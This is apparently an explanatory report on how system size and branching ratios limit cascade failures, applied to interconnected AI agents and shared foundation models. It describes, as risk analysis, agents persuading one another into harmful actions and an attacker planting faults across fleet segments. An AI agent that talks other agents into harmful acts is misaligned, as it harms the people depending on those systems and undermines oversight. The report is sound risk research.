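# How system size limits the largest cascade, and whether connecting AI systems across sectors raises that limit

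## Cascades, power laws and cutoffs

A cascade is a failure that spreads from one component of a system to others. When a power line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may trip too. When a bank defaults, its creditors may run short of money, and some may default in turn. Most cascades stop after a few steps, but a few spread through a large part of the system. One answer to how large a cascade can get is that the system's size sets the limit, since a failure cannot spread to components that are not there. Some argue that as AI systems in different sectors begin to act on one another and run on the same few models, they merge into one larger system, which raises the limit until the worst plausible failure is a catastrophe for civilization rather than a local incident. Whether that is right depends on what causes the limit and what "limit" means.

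A wildfire is a cascade in which each burning tree can ignite the trees around it, and it ends when nothing unburnt lies within reach. Its size is measured by the area it burns. Aschwanden (2021), in *Finite System-Size Effects in Self-Organized Criticality Systems*, cites official US figures showing that, of 1.4 million wildfires since 2000, 197 burned more than 100,000 acres (about one in 7,000) and 13 burned more than 500,000 (about one in 108,000). He then asks how large the largest possible wildfire could be. The same question applies to blackouts, bank failures and software faults, where the size of a cascade usually means the number of components it affects.

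### How a power law differs from a bell curve

Many quantities cluster around a typical value. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of human height, which roughly follows a bell curve. The tallest man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. City populations follow a power law and vary far more. New York had 8 million people in the 2000 census and the smallest American town in the record books had 52, a ratio of about 150,000.

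Under a power law, the chance of an event larger than some size *s* falls as *s* raised to a fixed negative power. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) uses this form for both cities and blackouts:

P(size > *s*) = (*s* / *s*_min)^(−*a*)

Here *s*_min is the size at which the power law begins and *a* is the exponent. If *a* is 1, an event ten times larger is ten times rarer, and this stays true all the way up. (Newman and many others quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is larger by one, so an avalanche exponent of 1.5 in the physics literature means *a* = 0.5 here.)

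In any real system, events above some size are much rarer than the power law predicts. That size is the cutoff, and the whole distribution is a truncated power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give the usual formula, in which the density is proportional to *x*^(−α) · e^(−λ*x*). When *x* is well below 1/λ, the exponential factor is close to 1. Beyond 1/λ, it quickly pulls the density far below the power law.

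The numbers below come from these formulas with *a* = 1 and a smallest cascade of one component. The bell curve has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.34, so a cascade has the same one-in-ten chance of exceeding 10 components as under the plain power law.

| Chance of a cascade larger than | Bell curve | Power law, no cutoff | Power law, cutoff at 1,000 | Power law, cutoff at 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
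| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 72 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 20 |
| 100 | effectively never | 1 in 100 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 105 |
| 1,000 | effectively never | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10,000 | effectively never | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2.6 billion | 1 in 67,000 |

On the bell curve a cascade of 20 is already a freak event. On the power law a cascade of 1,000 is merely uncommon. The three power-law columns also barely differ until sizes approach the lower cutoff, so somebody who had watched only a hundred cascades could not say which column they came from. This is why Aschwanden separates a temporary maximum, the largest event in a short record, from an absolute maximum that would still hold in a much longer one. (How to estimate a cutoff from past events is a statistical problem of its own.)

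### What puts the limit there

The simplest limit is the hard ceiling, which is the total number of components in the system. If the system in the table had only 5,000 components, the true chance in the bottom row would be zero in every column. Knowing the hard ceiling doesn't reveal whether cascades ever come near it.

A cutoff usually sits below the hard ceiling, and it can have different causes. The standard illustration of a finite-size cutoff, which is set by the size of the system, is the sandpile model, which *Self-organization without conservation* (Bonachela and Muñoz, 2009) describes in detail. Grains drop one at a time onto a grid. When a site holds more than a threshold amount, it topples and passes its sand to its neighbours, some of which may topple too. The avalanche runs until every site is stable, and then the next grain falls. In the basic version, sand can leave only over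 the edge of the grid. Avalanche sizes then follow a power law up to a maximum that increases with the size of the grid.

If a little sand vanishes at every toppling, an avalanche weakens as it travels and dies out after some typical size that depends on the rate of loss. This limit is a damping cutoff, and it stays the same on a grid ten times as wide. According to Bonachela and Muñoz, any such loss inside a sandpile, however small, is enough to break the unlimited power law.

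The claim about AI depends almost entirely on which of these two cutoffs applies. If cascades stop because they run out of components, a bigger system allows larger ones, but adding components does not change the cutoff if cascades stop because each failure causes, on average, fewer than one further failure.

One set of cascade sizes is not enough to tell whether the cutoff comes from the system's size or from its distance from the critical point, because both bend the curve in much the same way. At the critical point, only the system's size limits the cascades. A long stretch of clean power law does not distinguish the two cutoffs either. In the simulated magnets of *Disorder-Induced Critical Phenomena in Hysteresis*, power laws ran over several factors of ten even when the system was far from the critical point. Sethna (2022), in *Power laws in physics*, recommends varying the size of the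 system and checking whether the cutoff moves with it. Stars naturally vary in size, and Aschwanden finds that larger stars have larger maximum flares, which he interprets as a finite-size limit that comes from the star's surface area.

A cutoff can move because researchers observe more of a system, even if the system itself hasn't changed. Yu, Klaus and colleagues (2014), in *Scale-Invariant Neuronal Avalanche Dynamics and the Cut-Off in Size Distributions*, recorded bursts of activity in the cortex of two resting monkeys with arrays of 96 electrodes, then repeated the analysis with smaller groups of those electrodes. The burst sizes followed a power law up to the number of electrodes in the group and fell off faster beyond it, so the cutoff rose as more electrodes were included, although the brains were the same. Similarly, if a register of AI incidents covers only one firm or one country,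 its largest entry may reflect its coverage.

### Three claims inside "connecting systems raises the cap"

Suppose a few links connect two previously separate networks of 1,000 components each. "The cap has risen" could then mean that the hard ceiling, the cutoff, or the chance of exceeding some fixed level of harm has risen. Any one of these can rise without the other two.

Connecting two networks of 1,000 components each raises the hard ceiling on cascade size from 1,000 to 2,000 as soon as a single link can carry a failure, however rarely. This is easy to establish but not very informative alone. If cascades in both networks normally die out within 50 components, they will still do so after the link is added, and the new ceiling reflects only how the components are connected.

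The cutoff can rise while the ceiling stays fixed. Adding links among the same 2,000 components, or removing some of the breakers and checks that absorb failures, lets cascades travel further without making the system larger.

For people affected by cascades, what matters is the chance of exceeding a fixed size, and that chance can fall even when the cutoff rises. In the last two columns of the table, suppose that connection raises the cutoff from 1,000 to 10,000 components, but that the joined systems can also back each other up, so only a tenth as many cascades start. Cascades above 1,000 components then happen about half as often as before. Cascades above 10,000 components happened once in 2.6 billion triggers before connection, and now happen once for every 670,000 of those original triggers, which is nearly four thousand times as often. Connection therefore makes cascades above a given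 size less likely if that size is small enough and can make them far more likely if it is larger, so whether the system is safer depends on the size chosen.

The chance of the largest possible event can also change while its size stays the same. Duplat, Douin and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical confinement creates quasi-critical scale-free dynamics*, simulated a simple earthquake model on a grid of 256 by 256 sites. A toppling site passes on only part of its energy, and the experimenter sets how much is lost. At losses below 2%, the cutoff shrank as the loss grew, as expected when damping sets the cutoff. Above 2%, the largest avalanche grew back towards the size of the whole grid, but the power law steepened, so these system-wide events became increasingly rare. Bonachela and Muñoz had earlier concluded that the same model is not truly critical once it loses energy. Duplat and colleagues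 partly agree, calling the state "quasi-critical", but they report from more than 15 months of simulation that system-wide events persist. So losing energy at each step does not always impose a fixed cutoff, at least in a model whose avalanches leave traces that affect later ones.

The three claims are linked in one case. If the harm in question is greater than the harm from losing every component of either network alone, no cascade confined to one network can cause it. Raising the hard ceiling is then necessary, but not sufficient, for a cascade to cause that much harm.

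### Components affected and harm done

Cascade size here counts components, but people mostly care about harm. A fault that stops ten thousand web shops for an hour is a larger cascade than one that stops the ventilators in three hospitals, but it does much less harm.

The choice of measure can determine whether a cutoff appears. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) measured the same failures by the energy customers did not receive, the power lost, and the time operators took to restore supply. For energy and power, the data gave moderate support to a plain power law, and statistical tests rejected a cutoff. For restoration time, a power law with a cutoff remained plausible. Aschwanden found a similar difference in solar flares, whose X-ray output has no visible upper limit in the data but whose durations seem to stop at around six hours.

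Harm also depends on what else is happening at the time. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions a cyclone that destroys electrical infrastructure and leaves people exposed to the deadly heat wave that follows. The same number of broken power lines would lead to far fewer deaths in mild weather.

### How large is "civilization scale"?

There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that no precise definition is universally accepted. Kemp and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They use "global decimation risk" for the equivalent risk with a 10% loss. They describe both figures as partly arbitrary, though a 10% loss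 has a precedent and a 25% loss does not. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and practised forecasters estimated the odds of global disasters, also set its threshold for a catastrophe at 10% of humanity, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). A HuffPost article on a 2016 report about such risks puts the toll of the 1918 influenza at up to one person in twenty and that of the Black Death at nearer one in six.

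The lower figure is fairer for testing the claim about AI because it is easier to reach. A civilization-scale event is therefore one that kills at least a tenth of humanity (some 800 million people today) and severely disrupts critical systems, or one that brings lasting collapse to the systems most people depend on. The second criterion has no numerical threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) analyse collapse and extinction separately in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and don't propose a threshold either. They judge whether collapse is irreversible by whether the capacity to restore a viable civilization survives. They also insist that evidence for one step on such a path, such as severe disruption, is not evidence for the steps after it.

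### The question for AI

One AI system might trade for a bank, a second bid for a utility in the electricity market, a third help a hospital with diagnosis, and a fourth write and install software. If the four have no contact, an error in the trading system costs the bank money but doesn't affect the others. Two developments could let the error spread.

AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text or predictions, increasingly act on one another. *Looking Forward* (2025) describes how errors in one agent can cascade across the agents that depend on it. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) gives an example in which bidding agents overburden the software that controls a grid and destabilize the grid. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical mistake in an AI-run grid that blacks out a whole society. These are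 illustrations rather than records of events, and the last paper describes research on the subject as just beginning.

The other development is that many deployments run on the same model. If that model has a flaw, a bank, a utility and a hospital that use it can all fail on the same day, even if their systems never exchange a message. The size of this common-cause failure depends on how many deployments share the flaw, so a cutoff on cascade size does not limit it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) analyzes this mathematically for finance. In its model, sharing a foundation model sets a minimum on the average loss in the worst cases, and adding more agents does not reduce that minimum. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes a related point about critical functions that all rely on a few cloud and model providers. Better models may not help. In the simulated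 market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), more capable models behaved more alike, which improved prices when their shared information was accurate and did damage when it was false.

Agents that share a model can also act on one another, and the two mechanisms would then reinforce each other, since an agent with the same blind spot as its neighbour is less likely to catch the neighbour's mistake. Sectors already depend on one another. Hospitals need electricity, and electricity companies need software and banks, so much of the hard ceiling's height predates AI agents. The claim that AI raises the limit to civilization scale therefore requires more than new links. It requires that cascades today stop because they reach the edge of a sector, rather than dying out on their own, and that the joined systems control enough that losing them together could kill hundreds of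 millions of people or cause an unrecoverable collapse.

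## Theory: when system size limits a cascade

The branching ratio *m* is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. It mostly determines whether a cascade dies out by itself or runs until few components are left to fail. The simplest theory ignores system size, so it gives the limit that damping alone would impose. Having a finite number of components changes that limit a great deal or not at all, depending on how close *m* is to 1.

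### From the branching ratio to cascade sizes

Suppose one component fails and directly causes a random number of further failures, *m* on average, and each of those does the same independently. Mathematicians call this a branching process. The first failure leads to *m* failures on average at the next step, *m*² at the step after that, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the average cascade therefore contains 1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*) failures, which is 10 at *m* = 0.9 and 100 at *m* = 0.99.

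We can derive the full distribution of cascade sizes if we assume that the number of failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, the standard choice when a failure has many possible consequences and each is unlikely. In a cascade of exactly *s* failures, every failure except the first is caused by another failure in the cascade, so the *s* failures must cause *s* − 1 failures in total. The total number caused by *s* failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean *ms*, so the chance that it equals *s* − 1 is e^(−*ms*) · (*ms*)^(*s*−1) / (*s* − 1)!.

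That figure includes some impossible cases. If the first failure causes nothing, for example, the cascade ends there, whatever the later ones would have caused. A counting argument shows that exactly one in *s* of the cases describes an unbroken cascade, so we divide by *s*:

P(size = *s*) = e^(−*ms*) · (*ms*)^(*s*−1) / *s*!

For *s* = 1 this is e^(−*m*), which is the chance that the first failure causes no others, as it should be. For large *s*, Stirling's approximation replaces *s*! with *s*^*s* · e^(−*s*) · √(2π*s*), and most of the factors cancel:

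P(size = *s*) ≈ *s*^(−3/2) · e^(−*s*/*s*_c) / (*m*√(2π)), where 1/*s*_c = *m* − 1 − ln *m*

This is a power law truncated at a cutoff of *s*_c. Well below the cutoff, the chance of a cascade larger than *s* falls as *s*^(−1/2). When *m* is close to 1, ln *m* is close to −(1 − *m*) − (1 − *m*)²/2, so the first-order terms cancel and the cutoff is about 2/(1 − *m*)². This approximation gives 200 at *m* = 0.9 and 20,000 at *m* = 0.99, compared with 187 and about 19,900 from the exact formula. Halving the distance to the critical point roughly quadruples the cutoff. At *m* = 1 the exponential factor disappears, leaving a pure power law.

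Kádár and Kun (2019), in *System size dependent avalanche statistics in the limit of high disorder*, derived the same cutoff for a bundle of fibres under load, where a breaking fibre passes its load to the others and may break some of them. The burst sizes in their simulations of a million fibres closely matched the formula.

The 3/2 exponent does not depend on the Poisson assumption. In *Crossover Behaviour In Driven Cascades*, Burridge (2013) obtained it with a different distribution that has an adjustable spread. But in his formula, making the number of consequences ten times as variable while holding *m* fixed raises the cutoff tenfold. In an extreme case where one failure in ten causes nine others and the rest cause none, *m* is still 0.9, but the cutoff is about 1,500 instead of 187. A system with a few heavily connected hubs can therefore have much larger cascades than *m* alone suggests.

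### Three regimes in a finite system

In a real system, a failed component usually cannot fail again until someone repairs it, so each failure leaves fewer components that can still fail. This depletion is how system size limits a cascade. Depletion also occurs in the basic model of epidemic theory, SIR (susceptible, infected, recovered), where each person catches the disease at most once and is equally likely to infect anyone else. A system is well mixed if each component is equally likely to affect any other.

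Below the critical point, depletion has little effect. *Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics* (2012) reports that a finite number of people catch the disease well below the threshold, while a finite fraction of the population does well above it. According to *Exploring the threshold of epidemic spreading for a stochastic SIR model* (2019), the infinite-system result for the average outbreak should hold in a finite system as long as 1/(1 − *m*) is far smaller than the population *N*.

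The cutoff is more sensitive than the average. According to *Critical scaling of stochastic epidemic models* (2007), system size determines the cutoff when the branching ratio *m* is within roughly *N*^(−1/3) of 1, the critical point. This window narrows as the system grows, from about 0.05 on either side of 1 for 10,000 components to about 0.02 for 100,000.

A rough argument shows how the cutoff depends on *N* at the critical point, where the branching ratio *m* is 1. Once *s* components have failed, a share *s*/*N* of the targets of any new failure has already failed, so *m* drops to about 1 − *s*/*N*. Substituting this into 2/(1 − *m*)² gives a cutoff of 2*N*²/*s*². The cascade reaches this cutoff when *s* = 2*N*²/*s*², so *s*³ ≈ 2*N*² and *s* is roughly *N*^(2/3). *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold* reports the same scaling for the largest outbreak and an average outbreak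 size that grows as *N*^(1/3).

Above the critical point, some cascades still die out early by chance, but any that survives takes a fixed share *S* of the system. To find *S*, consider one component after the cascade has ended. The failed components have hit it *mS* times on average, and the chance that none of those hits occurred is e^(−*mS*). That chance must equal the share that survived, so

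*S* = 1 − e^(−*mS*)

Below *m* = 1, the only solution is *S* = 0. *S* is 0.176 at *m* = 1.1 and about 0.8 at *m* = 2. Because *S* is a share, the number of failures at any fixed *m* above 1 grows in direct proportion to *N*.

The *N*^(2/3) result assumes that a component fails only once. Software restarts, and an agent that has recovered from one bad instruction can accept another. In epidemics where people can catch the disease repeatedly, *Critical scaling of stochastic epidemic models* finds that depletion begins to matter at about *N*^(1/2) initial infections instead of *N*^(1/3). Kojima, Hosoda and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-size scaling and cutoff functions of critical avalanches under cubic saturation*, analysed a network whose units can fire any number of times, and found that the cutoff at the critical point depends on what stops the activity. If the limiting effect grows with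 the square of the number of active units, the total number of events in the largest avalanches grows in proportion to *N*. If it grows with the cube, it is weaker while activity is low, and the total grows as *N*^(4/3). The total can exceed the number of units because each unit can fire more than once. Kojima and colleagues confirmed the 4/3 exponent with exact calculations for up to 600,000 units.

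### Joining ten systems of 10,000 components

Suppose we join ten separate well-mixed systems of 10,000 components each into one of 100,000. We assume for now that a failure still causes *m* others on average, and that these can be anywhere in the joined system.

| Branching ratio *m* | Damping cutoff, ignoring size | One system of 10,000 | Joined system of 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 187 | about 190 | about 190 |
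| 0.99 | about 19,900 | about 460 | about 2,150 |
| 1 | none | about 460 | about 2,150 |
| 1.1 | none | about 1,760 | about 17,600 |

The figures 460 and 2,150 are *N*^(2/3), so they are correct only up to a constant factor. The bottom row gives the typical size of a cascade that takes off, which happens after about one in six starting failures.

At *m* = 0.9, joining the systems has no effect, because cascades die out long before they exhaust even one of the original systems. At *m* = 1, the cutoff rises 4.6-fold while the system grows tenfold, so the largest cascades' share of the system falls from about 5% to 2%. In this model, connecting systems raises the limit in proportion to size only if *m* is already above 1, so that failures multiply.

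But links between systems usually add to the existing links. The branching ratio *m* is the number of links per component multiplied by the chance that a failure crosses each one. Suppose each component has 9 links and a failure has a 10% chance of crossing each one, which gives *m* = 0.9. Adding an average of 0.9 links per component raises *m* to 0.99, adding one raises it to 1, and adding two raises it to 1.1. So a small number of new links per component can move a system through every row of the table.

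When *m* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the cutoff in the joined system increases more than elevenfold, from about 190 to about 2,150. The chance that a single starting failure grows into a cascade of more than 1,000 failures increases from about 1 in 100,000 to more than 1 in 100. By contrast, the tenfold increase in size had no effect on the cutoff at *m* = 0.9.

System size still sets the limit after that step. At *m* = 0.99, damping alone would allow cascades of almost 20,000, but depletion stops them at around 2,150 because 0.99 lies inside the critical window for a system of this size. Damping would set the cutoff only once the system had about 2.8 million components, where *N*^(2/3) reaches 19,900. At *m* = 0.9, it does so from about 2,500 components. Adding links can therefore move a system from a damping cutoff to a finite-size cutoff without adding components, because a higher *m* lets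 cascades spread far enough for system size to limit them.

### When the branching ratio itself changes

So far *m* has been fixed, but operators add load and remove slack until something breaks, and then become more careful. Burridge's model includes this by letting the ease with which failures spread drift upward between cascades, with random fluctuations, and drop after each one in proportion to the cascade's size. As *m* approaches 1, the average cascade size grows without limit and the larger cascades push *m* back down, so a large system settles below the critical point. Its distance from that point depends on how fast *m* drifts upward.

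In one of Burridge's simulations, the system had a size of 100,000 and the drift held *m* near 0.9. If *m* had been fixed at that value, a cascade of 10,000 would effectively never have happened. Six of the five million simulated cascades were larger than that, because *m* occasionally came close to 1. Applying the cutoff formula to the average branching ratio would have missed all six. The model is optimistic in assuming that every cascade makes the system safer in proportion to the cascade's size.

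Size can also change the branching ratio directly. In the fibre bundles of Kádár and Kun, some fibres are far stronger than the rest, up to a fixed maximum strength. In a small bundle, the strongest fibre can hold the whole load alone, and the average burst size stays steady. Above a certain number of fibres, no single fibre can hold the load. The average number of fibres that one breakage triggers then climbs towards 1 as the load rises, and the bundle ends in a catastrophic avalanche. This happens even though the load is shared in the same way as in the small bundle.

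### Sandpiles and finite-size scaling

In a well-mixed system, every component can reach every other. Most physical systems have a geometry, and the sandpile model shows how the cutoff grows with system size in such systems. *Finite-size scaling of critical avalanches* (Yadav, Quadir and Jafri, 2022) uses the original sandpile rules on a square grid with sides of length *L*. A site topples when it holds four grains, giving one to each of its four neighbours. Sand can leave only over the edge, so avalanches have to carry it to the boundary, which keeps the pile near its critical point without outside adjustment.

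The cutoff then follows a scaling law:

*s*_c ∝ *L*^*D*

The exponent *D* measures how fast the largest avalanches grow with the length *L* of the system. If the law holds, the distributions from small and large grids fall on one curve when researchers divide every avalanche size by *L*^*D* and adjust the height of the curves in the same way. This is finite-size scaling, a stricter version of Sethna's check on whether the cutoff moves with system size.

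*D* depends on the model and on how size is measured. In a one-dimensional sandpile, avalanches are equally likely to have any size up to *L*, and *D* is 1. Yadav and colleagues quote a value of about 2.25 for the train model, a one-dimensional model of slipping blocks. In that model, doubling the length multiplies the cutoff by nearly five, because size counts every slip and a block can slip many times in one avalanche.

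Even in the original sandpile, the total number of topplings in an avalanche does not follow the simple law, particularly near the cutoff, although the avalanche's area (the number of different sites that topple) does. Yadav and colleagues also found that a larger grid made avalanches of any given small size less likely, roughly in proportion to 1/ln *N*. They take this as evidence that the exponent of the size distribution is exactly 1, whereas earlier studies had put it nearer 1.2. The average area in their simulations grew as *N*/ln *N*, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 sites multiplies it by about eight.

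That increase applies to a single larger sandpile whose parts are all equally tightly connected. Two sandpiles joined by a few links are a different system, which researchers have simulated separately.

### How far a failure's load travels

In the fibre bundle model, how far a broken fibre's load spreads can also determine whether system size matters. Hidalgo, Moreno and colleagues, in *A fracture model with variable range of interaction*, placed fibres of random strength on a square grid and raised the load until the weakest one broke. Its load then passed to the surviving fibres in shares that fell with distance *r* as *r*^(−γ). Every surviving fibre takes an equal share when γ is zero (global load sharing), and only the nearest neighbours take any when γ is very large (local load sharing). Hidalgo and colleagues ran at least 50 simulations for each setting, on grids from 33 to 257 fibres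 wide.

The cutoff in burst sizes grew with the grid under global load sharing but not under local load sharing. Under local sharing, the overloaded fibres sit around the edges of existing cracks and fibres further away carry much less stress, so a burst soon runs out of weak neighbours. The behaviour switched from one kind to the other at γ of about 2, so the system can behave as if fibres shared load equally when the load they pass on declines slowly enough with distance.

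The load per fibre that a bundle could bear did not depend on its size under global sharing, but under local sharing it fell in proportion to 1/ln *N*, because a larger bundle is more likely to contain a weak region and one such region can bring down the whole bundle. By that formula, the largest simulated bundle bears about a third less load per fibre than the smallest. Burst sizes don't measure this weakness, because they cover only the bursts before the final collapse, which breaks every fibre under either kind of sharing. So even if the cutoff stays the same as a system grows, the system may not be safe, because the same growth can make total collapse easier to start.

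When an AI agent fails, sharing is local if its work goes to one designated backup. If software distributes the work among all available agents, or the agents all trade in one market, sharing is closer to global, and connecting more agents raises the cutoff.

### The threshold among AI agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph by Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve, applies the same theory to a fleet of AI agents. A fault starts in one random agent and crosses each link between agents with a fixed probability. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when *m* < 1, the expected number of affected agents stays bounded, however large the fleet. They also prove that when *m* > 1, a single fault can spread to a share *S* of the fleet, where *S* = 1 − e^(−*mS*). In simulations with 4,000 agents, the share differed from the equation's prediction by an average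 of 0.005.

Splitting a fleet into isolated segments is the reverse of joining systems, so the same mathematics gives its benefit. At *m* = 2, one fault can affect about 80% of an undivided fleet, 40% of a fleet split into two segments, and 5% of one split into sixteen. These reductions apply to a fault with one starting point. An attacker who plants faults in every segment at once can still affect about 80% of the fleet.

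Agents can also spread failures by persuading each other to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee treat persuasion as a second set of links with its own branching ratio. If the technical links have a ratio of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, neither can sustain a large cascade alone, but the total of 1.2 lets a fault reach 31% of the fleet. If persuasion alone has a ratio above 1, dividing the technical network does not contain the spread.

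Adding the two ratios assumes that an agent talked into a harmful action then spreads the fault through both kinds of link, which one could reasonably reject. If the agent can only persuade others and has no technical fault to pass on, the larger ratio decides the outcome, and ratios of 0.8 and 0.4 produce no large cascade. Nagaraj and Lee think spread through both kinds of link is the more common case when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often writing something that other agents will read. All their numbers are illustrative, and only measurements of spread among real agents could show which side of the threshold a given fleet is on.

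### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure can happen even when the branching ratio is zero, and it can affect at most every user of the shared component. If ten firms each run 10,000 agents and each firm uses a different, unrelated model, a defective update to one model can disable at most 10,000 agents. If all ten firms use the same model, the update can disable up to 100,000. The share that fails depends on how many agents run the affected version and use it in the affected way.

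The monograph's model shows why a large fleet does not average this risk away. Suppose a shared shock has a 3% chance of occurring and causes every agent one unit of harm, and each agent's own mishaps add an average of 0.15 units. The expected harm per agent is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. As the fleet grows, the agents' own mishaps average out to 0.15 per agent, but the shock still hits every agent at once. It occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the average harm per agent in those cases approaches 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. A simulation with up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752. Because harm per agent levels off, total harm in those cases grows in proportion to the number of agents.

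Segmentation does not remove this shared exposure if it only cuts the links between agents, because the shock reaches each agent through the AI model they share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* also uses "segmentation" to mean reducing the fraction of agents that depend on the shared component, which does help. In the paper's model of irreversible harm, halving that fraction halves the part of the harm that comes from the shared shock. So does halving the harm an exposed agent can do, for instance by withdrawing its permission to take the dangerous action. The paper's model assumes that actions cannot be undone, so reviewing them afterwards makes no difference. A firewall between a bank's agents and a hospital's therefore addresses the risk from connecting the two sectors, but not the separate risk from running both on the same AI model.

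Shared faults also weaken the protection from damping. The cutoff of 190 at *m* = 0.9 applies to a cascade that starts with one failure. If a defective update disables 1,000 components at once (1% of the joined system), each starts its own cascade. Even if none of these cascades is unusually large, the monograph's equation for many simultaneous starts gives a total of about 7,300 failures, after accounting for depletion where the cascades overlap.

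Giving every agent a different model would remove the shared fault but might not remove the shared risk. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if agents rely more on one another's behaviour under stress, their average harm rises and falls together even when they have no component in common. They describe this increase in reliance as a conjecture that no experiment has yet tested.

These mechanisms are hard to tell apart from records of past failures, because simultaneous failures could come from a shared fault, spread between agents, or agents imitating one another. The monograph concludes that totals alone cannot separate the three, and proposes deliberately varying which agents can contact which and comparing the results.

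## Simulations: joined networks compared with separate ones

Simulations let researchers change only the links between components and see how the failures change, as Nagaraj and Lee propose doing with real agents. Most of this work uses models of power grids. The results conflict on whether a moderate number of links helps, largely because a link represents different things in different models.

### Two sandpiles joined by a few links

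In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) ran the sandpile model on two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node has three links inside its own network and, with probability *p* (the interconnectivity), one link to a node in the other network. A node topples when it holds as many grains as it has links, sending one grain along each. One grain in a hundred vanishes as it moves, so sand doesn't build up forever. For each value of *p*, they dropped two million grains at random and counted the topplings that followed.

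In the long run, a node with *k* links is equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to *k* − 1, so an arriving grain topples it with probability 1/*k*. A toppling node sends out *k* grains, so each toppling causes one more on average. This average, the branching ratio, falls to 0.99 after losses. Extra links don't change it, because a node with more links also needs more grains to topple.

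Raising *p* from 0.001 to about 0.075, which increased the links between the networks from about 2 to about 150, cut the chance of a cascade with more than 1,000 topplings in one of the networks by about 70%. Each network had 3,000 internal links. Beyond that value of *p*, the chance rose again. Large cascades that began in the other network became more common throughout, but at first an 80% fall in those that began within the first network more than offset this increase.

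The arithmetic of one toppling shows where the benefit comes from. A toppling node sends three grains to neighbours in its own network. Each neighbour has a fourth link with probability *p*, in which case the grain topples it with probability 1/4 instead of 1/3. The expected number of further topplings at home is therefore

3 × [(1 − *p*)/3 + *p*/4] = 1 − *p*/4

The toppling node may also have a link to the other network, and grains sent over such links cause an average of *p*/4 topplings there per home toppling. Each toppling still causes one more on average across both networks, but at *p* = 0.075 only 0.981 of that average occurs in the home network. If no load came back, this loss alone would limit home cascades to a few thousand topplings. With few links, little load returns, because most cascades are small and the other network usually absorbs what it receives. With many links, load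 returns more easily, and the extra links also let both networks hold more sand.

Links had the opposite effect on small cascades. Those with up to 51 topplings in one network became steadily more common as *p* rose, while those with 100 to 150 were most common at *p* of about 0.05. Over a long run, as many grains must vanish as fall. Each move destroys a grain with probability 1%, so each dropped grain leads to an average of 100 moves, or about 33 topplings, at any value of *p*. If links make the largest cascades rarer, smaller ones must make up the difference. Brummitt and colleagues compare suppressing small cascades with putting out every small forest fire, which leaves more fuel for a large one. An operator trying to avoid large failures would build about 150 links, even though small failures are least common with none.

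The minimum appeared for every cutoff for a "large" cascade between 400 and 1,500 topplings. It moved to a *p* of about 0.12 in networks half the size, and to about 0.2 when each node in those smaller networks had four internal links. Brummitt and colleagues also simulated cascades on the layouts of two real, connected grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes. Increasing the number of links between the grids from zero to the actual eight, and then to sixteen, made the largest cascades inside one grid smaller. Adding links within a single network had no such effect.

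The networks' operators might disagree about how many links to build between them. When Brummitt and colleagues joined a network with three links per node to one with four, the weaker network had its fewest large cascades at *p* of about 0.05 and the stronger one at about 0.3. The weaker network also takes more damage from the stronger one's cascades than it causes in return, which gives each operator a reason to build more capacity than the other.

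### Larger cascades in the combined system

The largest cascades across both networks together grew as *p* rose, even over the range where each network on its own became safer. In a version with 1,000 nodes per network, raising *p* from 0.005 to 0.1 added an average of about 205 topplings to each of the largest cascades (standard deviation 92).

New links could cause this growth by opening paths between the networks or by increasing the load the networks hold. To separate these effects, Brummitt and colleagues removed an inside link from each node that gained an outside one, which kept the number of links and the total capacity the same. The largest cascades then grew by only 1.4 topplings, with a standard deviation of 2.6. In the original version, the new links had added capacity for about 190 grains, close to the 205 extra topplings. Nearly all the growth therefore came from the added load.

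The control's lowest setting already has about five links between the networks, so it does not show what the first few links do. The control also used a loss rate of 5%, while the runs that located the minimum on networks of the same size used 2%. A higher loss rate stops cascades sooner and could hide an effect that appears only in very large cascades.

In practice, new links usually do bring new load. Brummitt and colleagues point out that utilities normally add lines between grids and keep the existing ones, often to carry more power. Even so, an increase of 205 topplings is modest for a system of 2,000 nodes, whereas joining the two networks doubled the hard limit on cascade size.

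The model cannot show whether system size sets the cutoff in a real grid, because the researchers chose the loss rate so that the largest cascades would topple almost a whole network. When they doubled the number of nodes and kept the loss rate the same, the results hardly changed, so the loss rate set the cutoff in that case.

### One large grid or many small ones

The sandpile is a crude model of a power grid because it ignores the physical laws that govern how electricity flows from generators to customers. In *Does size matter?*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014) used a more realistic model called OPA, named after the institutions that developed it (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska).

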